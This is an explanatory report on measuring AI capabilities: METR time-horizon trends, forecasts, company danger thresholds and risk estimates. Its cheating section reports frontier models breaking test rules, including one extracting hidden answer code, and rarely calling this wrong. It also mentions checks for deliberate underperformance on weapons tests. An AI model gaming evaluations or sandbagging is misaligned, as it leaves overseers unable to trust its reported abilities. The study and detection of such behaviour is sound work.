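A model that has seen a test's answers in training can score well without having the skill. Witkin raises this problem for METR's tasks in *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but about a third of the tasks in its largest collection have public solutions. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 task groups that METR took from that collection. Of those 35, 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. Testers can look for such contamination by comparing scores on public tasks with scores on private ones of similar difficulty, since much higher scores on the public tasks suggest memorisation.

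Weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are. Measured performance depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a programming benchmark by almost 40% over a basic one. For some of its hacking tests, AISI also gives models internet access and has the developers' filters switched off to measure the models' underlying ability. Those results show what a model could do for someone who got past the filters, rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

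Better elicitation can raise scores even if the models stay the same. A fixed setup avoids this but may suit some models better than others. METR ran the same tasks on five models with its old and new testing software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old version. GPT-4o's time horizon was about nine minutes with the old software and six with the new. A fixed setup is better for comparing models, but adapting the setup to a particular model gives better evidence of how dangerous that model could become in skilled hands.

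### Cheating

Agents can also pass a test by breaking its rules. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

- as failures: about 11 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40)
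- left out: 71 hours (13 to 11,400)
- as successes: more than 270 hours

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark results and partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but using that model as evidence that the trend had continued would be circular.

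Other frontier models also try to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it studied attempted to cheat in hacking tests, counting as cheating any shortcut that was forbidden or outside the scope of the task. Over 475 runs per model, the rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less.

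AISI used another AI model to search the records of each run for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the model may miss cases. When asked, the tested models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable alternative. Staff therefore read transcripts by hand before the institute publishes capability results, and to their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated those results. In the United States, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found cheating in its own tests and built a tool to search old transcripts for it.

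### Models missing from the record

METR tells readers not to treat its published results as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, staff time is limited, and METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public. In mid-2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

This gap matters more for some scenarios than others. A criminal who rents a model can only use a released one, so a record of public models is close to what the analyst needs. Runaway AI research would begin inside a company, with models that outsiders may not see for months. A public record would show the necessary ability late, possibly after the company had started using it.

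### Are the human times good enough?

Witkin argues that METR's graph of time horizons supports no meaningful conclusions, mainly because of how METR timed people. METR recruited its testers largely through its staff's professional networks and recorded only about three successful attempts per task. It paid the testers by the hour, which rewarded slow work, although it also paid bonuses for success and speed. On a small set of real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

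METR acknowledges in its guidance that its times probably overstate how long professionals who know the project would take. Rein defends the choice of people by arguing that they should be the kind who would do such tasks in real life. A random passer-by's time would be less useful.

Defenders of the graph also reply that the trend holds even if the human times are wrong. If every task really takes a fifth as long, every horizon shrinks to a fifth and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time, and that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times. This is a good answer, and it means growth could be slower than the graph suggests, but it doesn't justify discarding the graph. One reader, replying to the article, asks instead how far people should change their views because of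 the graph, and suggests that critics make predictions that new measurements could test.

### Does any scale of capability have equal units?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, where going from 10 to 11 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 21. This objection is deeper because it would apply even if every measurement were perfect. A score of six out of ten on a mathematics test is 50% higher than four out of ten, but that doesn't mean the first person is 50% better at mathematics. The scores rank the two people without showing how far apart they are.

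Time horizons have a real unit, the hour, but each extra hour may not represent the same gain in ability. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis finds that absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons.

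The Epoch index has a different weakness. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the formula, which assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark. In the version by Ho and colleagues, each added unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40. Steady growth on the index and exponential growth in the time horizon can therefore describe the same progress, so we can't tell from either graph whether AI is "really" improving steadily or explosively.

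Lewis also doubts that the two measures independently confirm faster progress since 2024. Around that time, developers released models trained to reason step by step, and researchers introduced many new tests of reasoning. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, the acceleration in both measures could be partly due to the tests. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

Researchers may not dispute much of this. One commenter on the essay, whose full title is *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees. Another suggested asking narrower questions, such as how likely a model is to enable a terrorist to produce a new virus, and testing exactly that. Lewis also recommends arguing about specifics where possible.

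The objection rules out statements such as "this model is twice as capable", but an analyst rarely needs them to judge a scenario. For example, an analyst can find out whether a model can get from an office network into a control system by testing it on that one task, which doesn't require a scale with equal units.

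## Fitting a trend and extending it

A test of the bottleneck step shows whether today's models can do it. If they can't, analysts usually estimate when later models might by fitting a line to past results and extending it. Time horizons are a good example, because METR's measurements cover models going back to 2019 and several outside analysts have checked them.

### The formula

If a time horizon grows exponentially, it follows this formula:

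h(t) = h₀ × 2^((t − t₀)/d)

- h(t) is the horizon at date t.
- t₀ is the starting date.
- h₀ is the horizon at the starting date.
- d is the doubling time, in the same unit as t.

Rearranging the formula gives the time until the horizon reaches a chosen level T:

t − t₀ = d × log₂(T/h₀)

The term log₂(T/h₀) is the number of doublings needed. Going from 5 hours to 40 takes three doublings, so with a doubling time of four months it takes a year.

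To estimate d, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, and fits a line to the points. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and d is one divided by the slope. METR normally fits only the models that beat all earlier ones when they came out. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that release dates are not used to calculate the horizons. The method therefore doesn't force the points onto a line, so the exponential growth is a real finding.

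### A worked projection

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of about 4.9 hours. One year later, the formula gives:

- 7-month doubling: 4.9 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 16 hours
- 3.6-month doubling: 4.9 × 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 49 hours

A work-month is about 167 hours. Reaching it from 4.9 hours takes log₂(167/4.9) ≈ 5.1 doublings. That is about 36 months at the slower rate, ending in November 2028, or about 18 months at the faster one, ending in May 2027.

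The starting value is uncertain too. The table repeats the calculation from both ends of METR's January 2026 confidence interval, 170 and 729 minutes.

| Horizon in November 2025 | One year later, 7-month doubling | One year later, 3.6-month doubling | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 hours | 9 hours | 29 hours | 41 or 21 |
| 4.9 hours | 16 hours | 49 hours | 36 or 18 |
| 12.15 hours | 40 hours | 122 hours | 26 or 14 |

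The two ends of the interval are about 2.1 doublings apart, so using one end instead of the other shifts every projected date by about 15 months at the slower rate or 8 months at the faster one, however distant the target is. An error in the doubling time shifts distant dates more than near ones, because it adds up with every doubling.

METR published its next set of results on 20 November 2026, almost exactly a year after Opus 4.5. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn that measuring the models is getting harder (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

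If a work week is 40 hours, the faster projection of 49 hours was close and the slower one of 16 hours was far too low. But the table shows that a 7-month doubling time also gives 40 hours if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the top of its confidence interval. Two measurements a year apart can't determine the doubling time when one of them is this uncertain, so the case for the faster rate depends on the whole series of models. METR had also added much longer tasks by November, so part of the difference could come from the change of test.

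### How the estimated doubling time changed

| Published | Models in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | frontier models up to late 2026 | about 3.6 months |

The three January figures come from the same analysis and differ only in how far back the fit goes. The figure for the fit since 2019 barely differs from Kwa and colleagues' original estimate, partly because METR reused the old results for models from before 2023 instead of re-testing them.

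The drop in doubling time from 196 days to 131 has two causes of similar size. On METR's old tasks, leaving out models from before 2023 shortened it from 196 days to 165. Switching to the new tasks shortened it to 131, so about half of the apparent speed-up came from METR measuring something slightly different. METR thinks the new tasks are better but acknowledges that they probably have a different mix of difficulty.

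The November figure falls between two January estimates, so it is weak evidence of any further speed-up during 2026, but it is strong evidence against a return to 7 months.

The trend was hard to read as it happened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, the newest model, had a horizon of a little over two hours, and Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

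### Scoring a forecast

A forecast made a few months later was too low. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to 24 because recent progress might be faster.

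By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast "much too conservative". METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the number literally. But of the 19 tasks estimated to take over eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

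Cotra's January forecast looks better after METR's November results. The 40-hour horizon is at her 80th percentile, so her median of 24 hours was too low, but her range just about covered the result. As of late November, the original median was closer than the revised guess of 100 hours (about 0.7 doublings away, compared with 1.3), although newer models could still change this before the year ends.

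The choice of trend explains most of the difference between the two forecasts. Extending 4.9 hours over the roughly 400 days from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026, using METR's January doubling times, gives about 20 hours on the long-run trend, 41 on the trend since 2023 and 110 on the trend since 2024. Cotra's first forecast was near the long-run trend and her revised guess was near the trend since 2024, but the trend since 2023 came closest to the November result. Nobody could have known in January which trend would hold, so a sensible forecast would have covered all three.

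### Has progress accelerated?

A shorter doubling time in recent years suggests acceleration, but a few unusually good models in a row could have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a more careful test on four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizons;
- an index combining several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming.

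Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to only the early data and checked how well the curve predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months. This is a better test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can follow past results closely and still forecast badly.

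Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Developers made other changes at around the same time, including more reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) and more computing while a model answers, so the test can't isolate the cause of the acceleration.

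The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line predicted best. Its rules allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically. Growing a virus in a laboratory has no such check, so an analyst shouldn't assume the faster rate for that step of a biological scenario.

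The estimated size of an acceleration also depends on when it is assumed to have begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* looks for a more recent break in the Epoch index. Progress after the break is 1.86 times as fast as before if the break is placed at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it is placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. Very few models came out after either date, so the larger figure mainly reflects one impressive release, Claude Mythos Preview. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a later METR estimate for Anthropic's models that is close to the smaller figure.

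### Do errors in the human times change the trend?

METR treats its figures for how long each task takes a human as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reanalyses the trend, allowing for errors in those figures.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 10% error would shift the work-month projection by only about two months in either direction. The horizons were less reliable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

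Such an error doesn't change the doubling time if it affects all tasks equally, but it shifts every projected date. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with the others, and true growth is faster than METR estimates. Witkin argues that METR overstates the times for long tasks the most, which would mean that growth is slower than METR estimates. Both errors could be present, and no one can tell which is larger unless METR releases more data.

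### Does each doubling represent the same progress?

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, examined a different assumption in METR's method, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from which of 26 models had solved them, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

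The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Elsewhere the curve was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

This curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line did, on all 12 scores the statisticians used. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 period. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The finding therefore changes how to read the early part of the graph much more than the recent part. The statisticians do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

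They also scored each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore track ability better than it tracks the length of task a model can do.

More importantly for projections, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay the same beyond about 30 hours, where METR's data in this analysis stopped. Horizons could jump from a week to several months with little improvement in ability if difficulty levels off for longer tasks, or stall if it rises more steeply.

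Cotra gives a reason to expect some levelling off. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging task, but they can divide a month-long project into parts. If every long project were a collection of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so neatly might take two months.

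### Higher reliability and real work

A scenario may require a model that succeeds more than half the time. METR's formula for the horizon at success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the model's success curve. When β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon is a ninth. If β is also the same for every model, both horizons have the same doubling time as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon stays two doublings behind it, and the 90% horizon stays 3.2 doublings behind. For the 80% horizon, that is a delay of about 7 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or 14 months if it is 7 months.

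In real work the delay may be longer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated 80% horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, the delay would be about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. If that continues, real work has a longer doubling time than METR's tasks, and the delay will keep growing. Four months at one company is too little to establish this, and Naam inferred the extrapolated horizons from the Epoch index. The evidence is still a good reason not to use METR's doubling time unchanged for a step that involves messy work.

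The definition of success can matter even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. Those people also fail more often as tasks get longer. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The measure suits the question of when AI will replace a human expert, but if the success curves for people and models have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model greatly changes where they cross, and therefore the horizon.

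### When different curves fit equally well

All the projections so far assume a constant doubling time. Progress might instead level off, or each doubling might take less time than the one before. The table compares three invented curves that start at 4.9 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months. In one, the horizon approaches a ceiling of 1,000 hours. In another, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

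| Curve | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 47 hours | 333 hours | 835 hours |
| Exponential | 49 hours | 498 hours | about 5,000 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 71 hours | about 6,700 hours | infinite |

After a year, all three results would fit easily inside the confidence interval for a single model like Opus 4.5, but two years later they differ enormously. The infinite value means only that the formula is no longer valid by then, since a doubling can't take zero time.

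METR's real data have the same problem. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted an exponential curve, two faster-than-exponential curves and one that levels off to METR's results. All four fitted about equally well. The exponential curve reached a one-month task in September 2028 on average, and the two faster curves did so in November 2027 and January 2028. Moss seems to count a month as about 730 hours rather than 167 working hours, which puts the target about two doublings beyond the work-month in the projection above.

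For a 125-year task, the average dates ranged from December 2029 to July 2032. The curve that levels off almost never reached either length. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date, but the data hardly changed Moss's initial assumption about that date. Any such date predicted from METR's graph therefore comes from the forecaster's own assumptions.

METR defends its use of an exponential curve. For models from 2019 to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or steady growth in hours. METR rejects a levelling-off curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in the data would change the estimated ceiling enormously. That sensitivity is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none. In the invented example, the curve with a ceiling was only about 4% below the exponential one after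 a year, a gap too small for any current test to detect.

The choice of curve matters little for a capability one or two doublings away, and an analyst can use the exponential formula with a wide range. For a capability ten doublings away, the past data can't show which curve is right, so the analyst needs evidence about what drives the growth, such as whether companies can keep increasing their computing power or whether AI will speed up its own development.

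## Setting danger thresholds and estimating the probability of harm

A trend can show when models will reach a given level of ability, but not which level is dangerous. Analysts therefore need to set a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which they judge a scenario possible or much more likely and want stronger safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets each threshold by tracing the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm.

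A danger threshold describes a real-world outcome, such as an AI helping an amateur make a weapon, that nobody can safely test in full. Developers therefore test models on a similar task, and what the results show depends on whether that task is easier or harder than the real one.

### Ruling danger out and showing that it is present

Suppose the threshold is the ability to get from a power company's office network into its control system. An easy test might use a copy of the network with a known weakness and no security team. Any model that could break into the real system should pass this test, so failing it is good evidence that a model is below the threshold. Passing is only weak evidence that a model has reached the threshold, because the real network is harder to break into.

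A hard test might have the model attack a faithful copy of a real network while professionals defend it. Passing would be strong evidence of danger, but failing would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might succeed against another network or on a later attempt.

The table uses invented pass rates. It assumes that before testing, an analyst estimates a 10% chance that a new model is above the threshold.

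| Test | Pass rate above the threshold | Pass rate below it | Chance of being above it after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 40% | 0.2% | 22% |
| Hard | 50% | 1% | 5% | 85% |

If the two results are independent, the analyst's estimate for a model that passes the easy test and fails the hard one ends up at about 12%, close to where it started.

Ruling danger out also depends on the model performing at its full ability. If dangerous models deliberately failed the easy test one time in five, a model that failed would still have a 3.6% chance of being dangerous, about twenty times the earlier figure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a check for deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks.

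OpenAI went from one kind of evidence to the other in under a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's highest threshold for hacking. It immediately tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was above the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In tests led by experts,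 Astra also took over a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

One version of the threshold requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". A browser and an operating system are only two systems, so OpenAI still had to extrapolate. But finding unknown flaws in some of the best-defended software is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score.

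Acting as soon as danger can't be ruled out means accepting false alarms. In the invented example, 78% of the models that pass the easy test are below the threshold. The alternative is to wait for proof while people are already using the model.

Danger becomes harder to rule out as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out confidently required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company had already stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Its current policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe. Such an argument can include new kinds of evidence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has met its own standard.

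### The thresholds in use

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, for each risk it tracks. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could create new ones. A model also reaches the Critical level for hacking if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on well-defended systems.

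Google has five critical levels and, below them, two tracked levels for significant but less than severe harm. A model reaches the critical level for hacking if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause severe additional expected harm. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

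The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) names four systemic risks that companies signing it must always assess. It leaves the companies to define measurable levels of risk.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | High and Critical | One critical and one tracked level, also covering nuclear and radiological weapons | Named, with nuclear and radiological weapons |
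| Hacking | No separate threshold | High and Critical | One critical level | Named |
| AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels | Not named separately |
| Loss of control | One threshold, for AI with access to sensitive assets | Related abilities under study | One tracked level, for stealth and situational awareness | Named |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Handled under other policies | One critical level, still exploratory | Named |

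The companies' thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's threshold for hacking describes what a model can do alone, while Google's describes how much harm the model's help would add. A model that made thousands of mediocre criminals more effective might therefore reach only Google's threshold. If a model could break into hardened systems but defenders fixed the flaws first, it might reach only OpenAI's.

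Google and Anthropic also measure uplift against different baselines. Google compares a model with a world without generative AI, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons allows a comparison with the best models of 2023. If AI already gave attackers some help in 2023, a new model will show less uplift against those models than against Google's baseline.

Companies also change how they define their thresholds. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, counts four editions of Google's framework in 23 months. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026. If two statements made a year apart both say a model is "below the threshold", they may therefore refer to different thresholds.

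### What company frameworks leave out

A threshold is useful only if reaching it leads to action. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how this should work. A company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs each danger level with a required level of protection and uses a model of the risk to explain why that protection is enough. The company stops if it can't provide the required protection.

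One assessment scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54%.

The companies were weak on three basic inputs to risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do instead of describing protections. Without these inputs, a company may be unable to show that its thresholds are at the right level.

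The scores measure what companies had written down, not what they did. They also reflect one view of good practice, because the criteria build on a scheme that SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study, helped develop. The study came out before Anthropic and Google rewrote their frameworks in 2026. But the main criticism still applies to Google, whose new framework requires staff to reduce risk to "an acceptable level" but gives no number for that level.

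Google may also judge its own release less risky if a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected. This is correct for a single release, since an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But if five companies reason this way, each can conclude that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the five models together add a lot. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could weaken standards across the industry.

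A danger threshold can also lack a planned response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 edition, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. When Astra approached that level, OpenAI had to work out many of the controls within weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises a revised framework.

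### Turning a capability into expected events

To state how much risk is acceptable, a company or government needs a number. A simple one is the expected number of catastrophes a year:

expected events = attempts × chance of success × uplift

The figures in this example are invented. If ten groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 0.001 chance of success without AI, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If AI makes success five times as likely, the expected number rises to 10 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years.

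If attacks are independent, the probability of at least one successful attack is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of successful attacks over the whole period. Over ten years, this probability is about 10% without AI and 39% with it.

The uplift in the formula applies to the whole attempt, but most studies measure it for only one step. The AI Security Institute's virus-recovery study, for example, covered only the writing of a laboratory protocol. If AI triples the chance of success at that step, it triples the chance that the whole attempt succeeds only if it doesn't change the chance of success at any other step.

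Safeguards and defences change the result, so a fuller formula is:

expected events = attempts × chance of success × [1 + s × (uplift − 1)] × (1 − d)

Here, s is the share of attempts in which attackers get past the model's safeguards, and d is the share of otherwise successful attacks that new defences stop. Attackers who can't get past the safeguards still have their original chance of success.

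| Situation, each added to the one before | Expected events a year |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.01 |
| AI with an uplift of 5 and no safeguards | 0.05 |
| Safeguards block four attempts in five | 0.018 |
| New defences stop half of the remaining successful attacks | 0.009 |
| Wider access triples the number of attempts | 0.027 |

With good enough defences, the risk can be lower than it was before AI, as in the fourth row. But if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, s becomes 1 and the last figure rises to 0.075.

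The number of people with access matters because a larger group is likely to include more attackers, though most users are harmless. Companies have started to limit access. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google has withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now. OpenAI planned to release Astra more widely but at first offered its most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers.

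Published safeguard scores can't be used directly as s, because they measure the share of requests refused and an attacker can try more than once. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tries ten times against Astra, with an independent 8.5% chance each time, has a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and can block them, so s could be much higher or lower than 8.5%.

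### Asking experts for the missing numbers

There have been too few AI-assisted catastrophes to measure these quantities, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, used Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Experts reviewed how a model performed on those tasks and estimated probabilities in an AI-assisted hacking scenario. The researchers found the method promising but in need of improvement.

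SaferAI developed the approach further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which presents nine models of different attacks. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques called MITRE ATT&CK.
2. Identify where AI could change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success or the damage.
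3. Ask experts how each of these would change at different benchmark scores. SaferAI used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. It also asked language models to play the part of experts.
4. Draw a value at random from the range for each quantity, calculate the risk, and repeat many times. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is.

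In the models, AI makes attacks more effective, speeds them up and brings more targets within reach, and which effect is largest depends on the attack. This breakdown is more useful than one overall figure because it shows what defenders should work on. The probabilities are still opinions, and adding simulated experts produces more estimates but no new observations of real attacks.

Ranges widen quickly when analysts multiply uncertain numbers. Suppose the central estimate is 0.05 events a year, and experts are 90% sure that each of the three quantities in the simple formula is within a factor of three of its central value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result runs from about 0.007 to 0.34 events a year, or from one event every 130 years to one every 3 years. The range is wider if the same experts are too pessimistic or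 too optimistic about all three quantities.

A result this uncertain can't show whether a company has met a limit of, say, 0.02 events a year. It can still help the company choose between protections, because halving the number of attempts halves the expected number of events whatever the other values are.

The method also stops working when the benchmark saturates. Once models score 100%, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the experts' answers for lower scores don't help distinguish between them.

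### Historical catastrophes as a starting point

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt instead collected records of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and counted how often events killed a given share of humanity. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year for such events.

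| Share of humanity killed | Historical rate per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

Between the 1% and 10% death thresholds, an event ten times as deadly is about a tenth as likely. The rate of the largest of these catastrophes implies roughly a 5% chance of one in 25 years.

These rates are a useful check on estimates of AI risk. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance *each year* that AI will cause an event that kills a tenth of humanity is predicting 50 times the historical rate of such events from all causes. That could be right, but it requires strong evidence that AI is different.

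The historical rates include every cause, so none of them is an estimate for AI alone. The record is also less complete for older events, and the period since about 1960 has been unusually calm. Extending the pattern to extinction would give about 0.02% a year, but that is little more than a guess, because the record could not include a human extinction.

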